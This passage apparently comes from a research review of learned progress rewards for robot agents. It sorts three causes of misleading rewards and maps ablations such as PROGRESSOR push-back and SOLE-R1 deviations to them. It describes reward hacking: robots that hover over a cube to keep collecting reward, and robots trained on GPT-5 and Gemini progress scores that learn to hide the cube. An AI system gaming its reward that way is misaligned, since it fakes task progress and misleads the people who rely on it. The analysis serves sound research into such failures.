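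ProgAgent averaged 74.1% success across three simulated tasks, compared with 73.1% for an agent that retrained on all its past data. Removing push-back clearly lowered success on the last task, which was to close a window. The two agents also differed in their learning algorithms and use of past experience, so ProgAgent's small lead is weak evidence about the reward.

Tan and colleagues use γΦ(o_t) − Φ(o_{t−1}) as the reward, where Φ is estimated progress, and cite the shaping theorem. But their formula has no task reward whose optimal policy the shaping could preserve, so overestimating progress in a final state can still mislead the agent.

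RARM, a model by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), compares short clips of the agent's attempt with reference clips and gives a reward only when it detects progress with high confidence, rather than lowering estimates afterward. This protects against overrated states, but an unfamiliar route that works may earn nothing, much as it does with push-back.

### Three causes of a misleading reward

Suppose a robot hovers over a cube, never picks it up, and keeps collecting reward. There are three possible explanations:

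- **Wrong labels.** The training data contain this state with a label that is too high, perhaps because a slow expert hesitated over the cube late in a recording.
- **Errors on unfamiliar states.** No recording contains the state, and the model has guessed from the short distance between gripper and cube.
- **A badly chosen reward formula.** The model correctly estimates progress at 0.3, but the robot receives 0.3 for every step it hovers, while a failed grasp might knock the cube away and lower the score.

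Each explanation needs a different fix. More recordings labelled by the same rule won't correct systematic errors in the labels. Accurate labels for expert states don't determine what the model predicts for other states, and even a perfect model can't fix a formula that rewards waiting. An experiment can identify a cause only if it changes the labels, the model's predictions for non-expert states, or the reward formula while holding the other two fixed.

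| Experiment | What changed | Cause it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Event2Reward with its event penalty on or off | what the model learned from the same recordings | wrong labels |
| PROGRESSOR with and without push-back | whether the model learned from the agent's attempts | errors on unfamiliar states |
| SOLE-R1 with and without random deviations | which failures the model had seen | mostly errors on unfamiliar states |
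| Goal-proximity imitation with a robot hand | how the reward used the same kind of progress estimate | reward formula |
| SOLE-R1 against GPT-5 and Gemini | the whole reward model | none on its own |

The SOLE-R1 ablation isolates the cause less well than the PROGRESSOR one because the deviations added new states and falling labels at the same time. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini can't isolate a cause, but it shows that exploitation isn't limited to rewards trained on time labels. The researchers asked those models directly for a progress score, without training them on t/T, and robots still learned to hide the cube.
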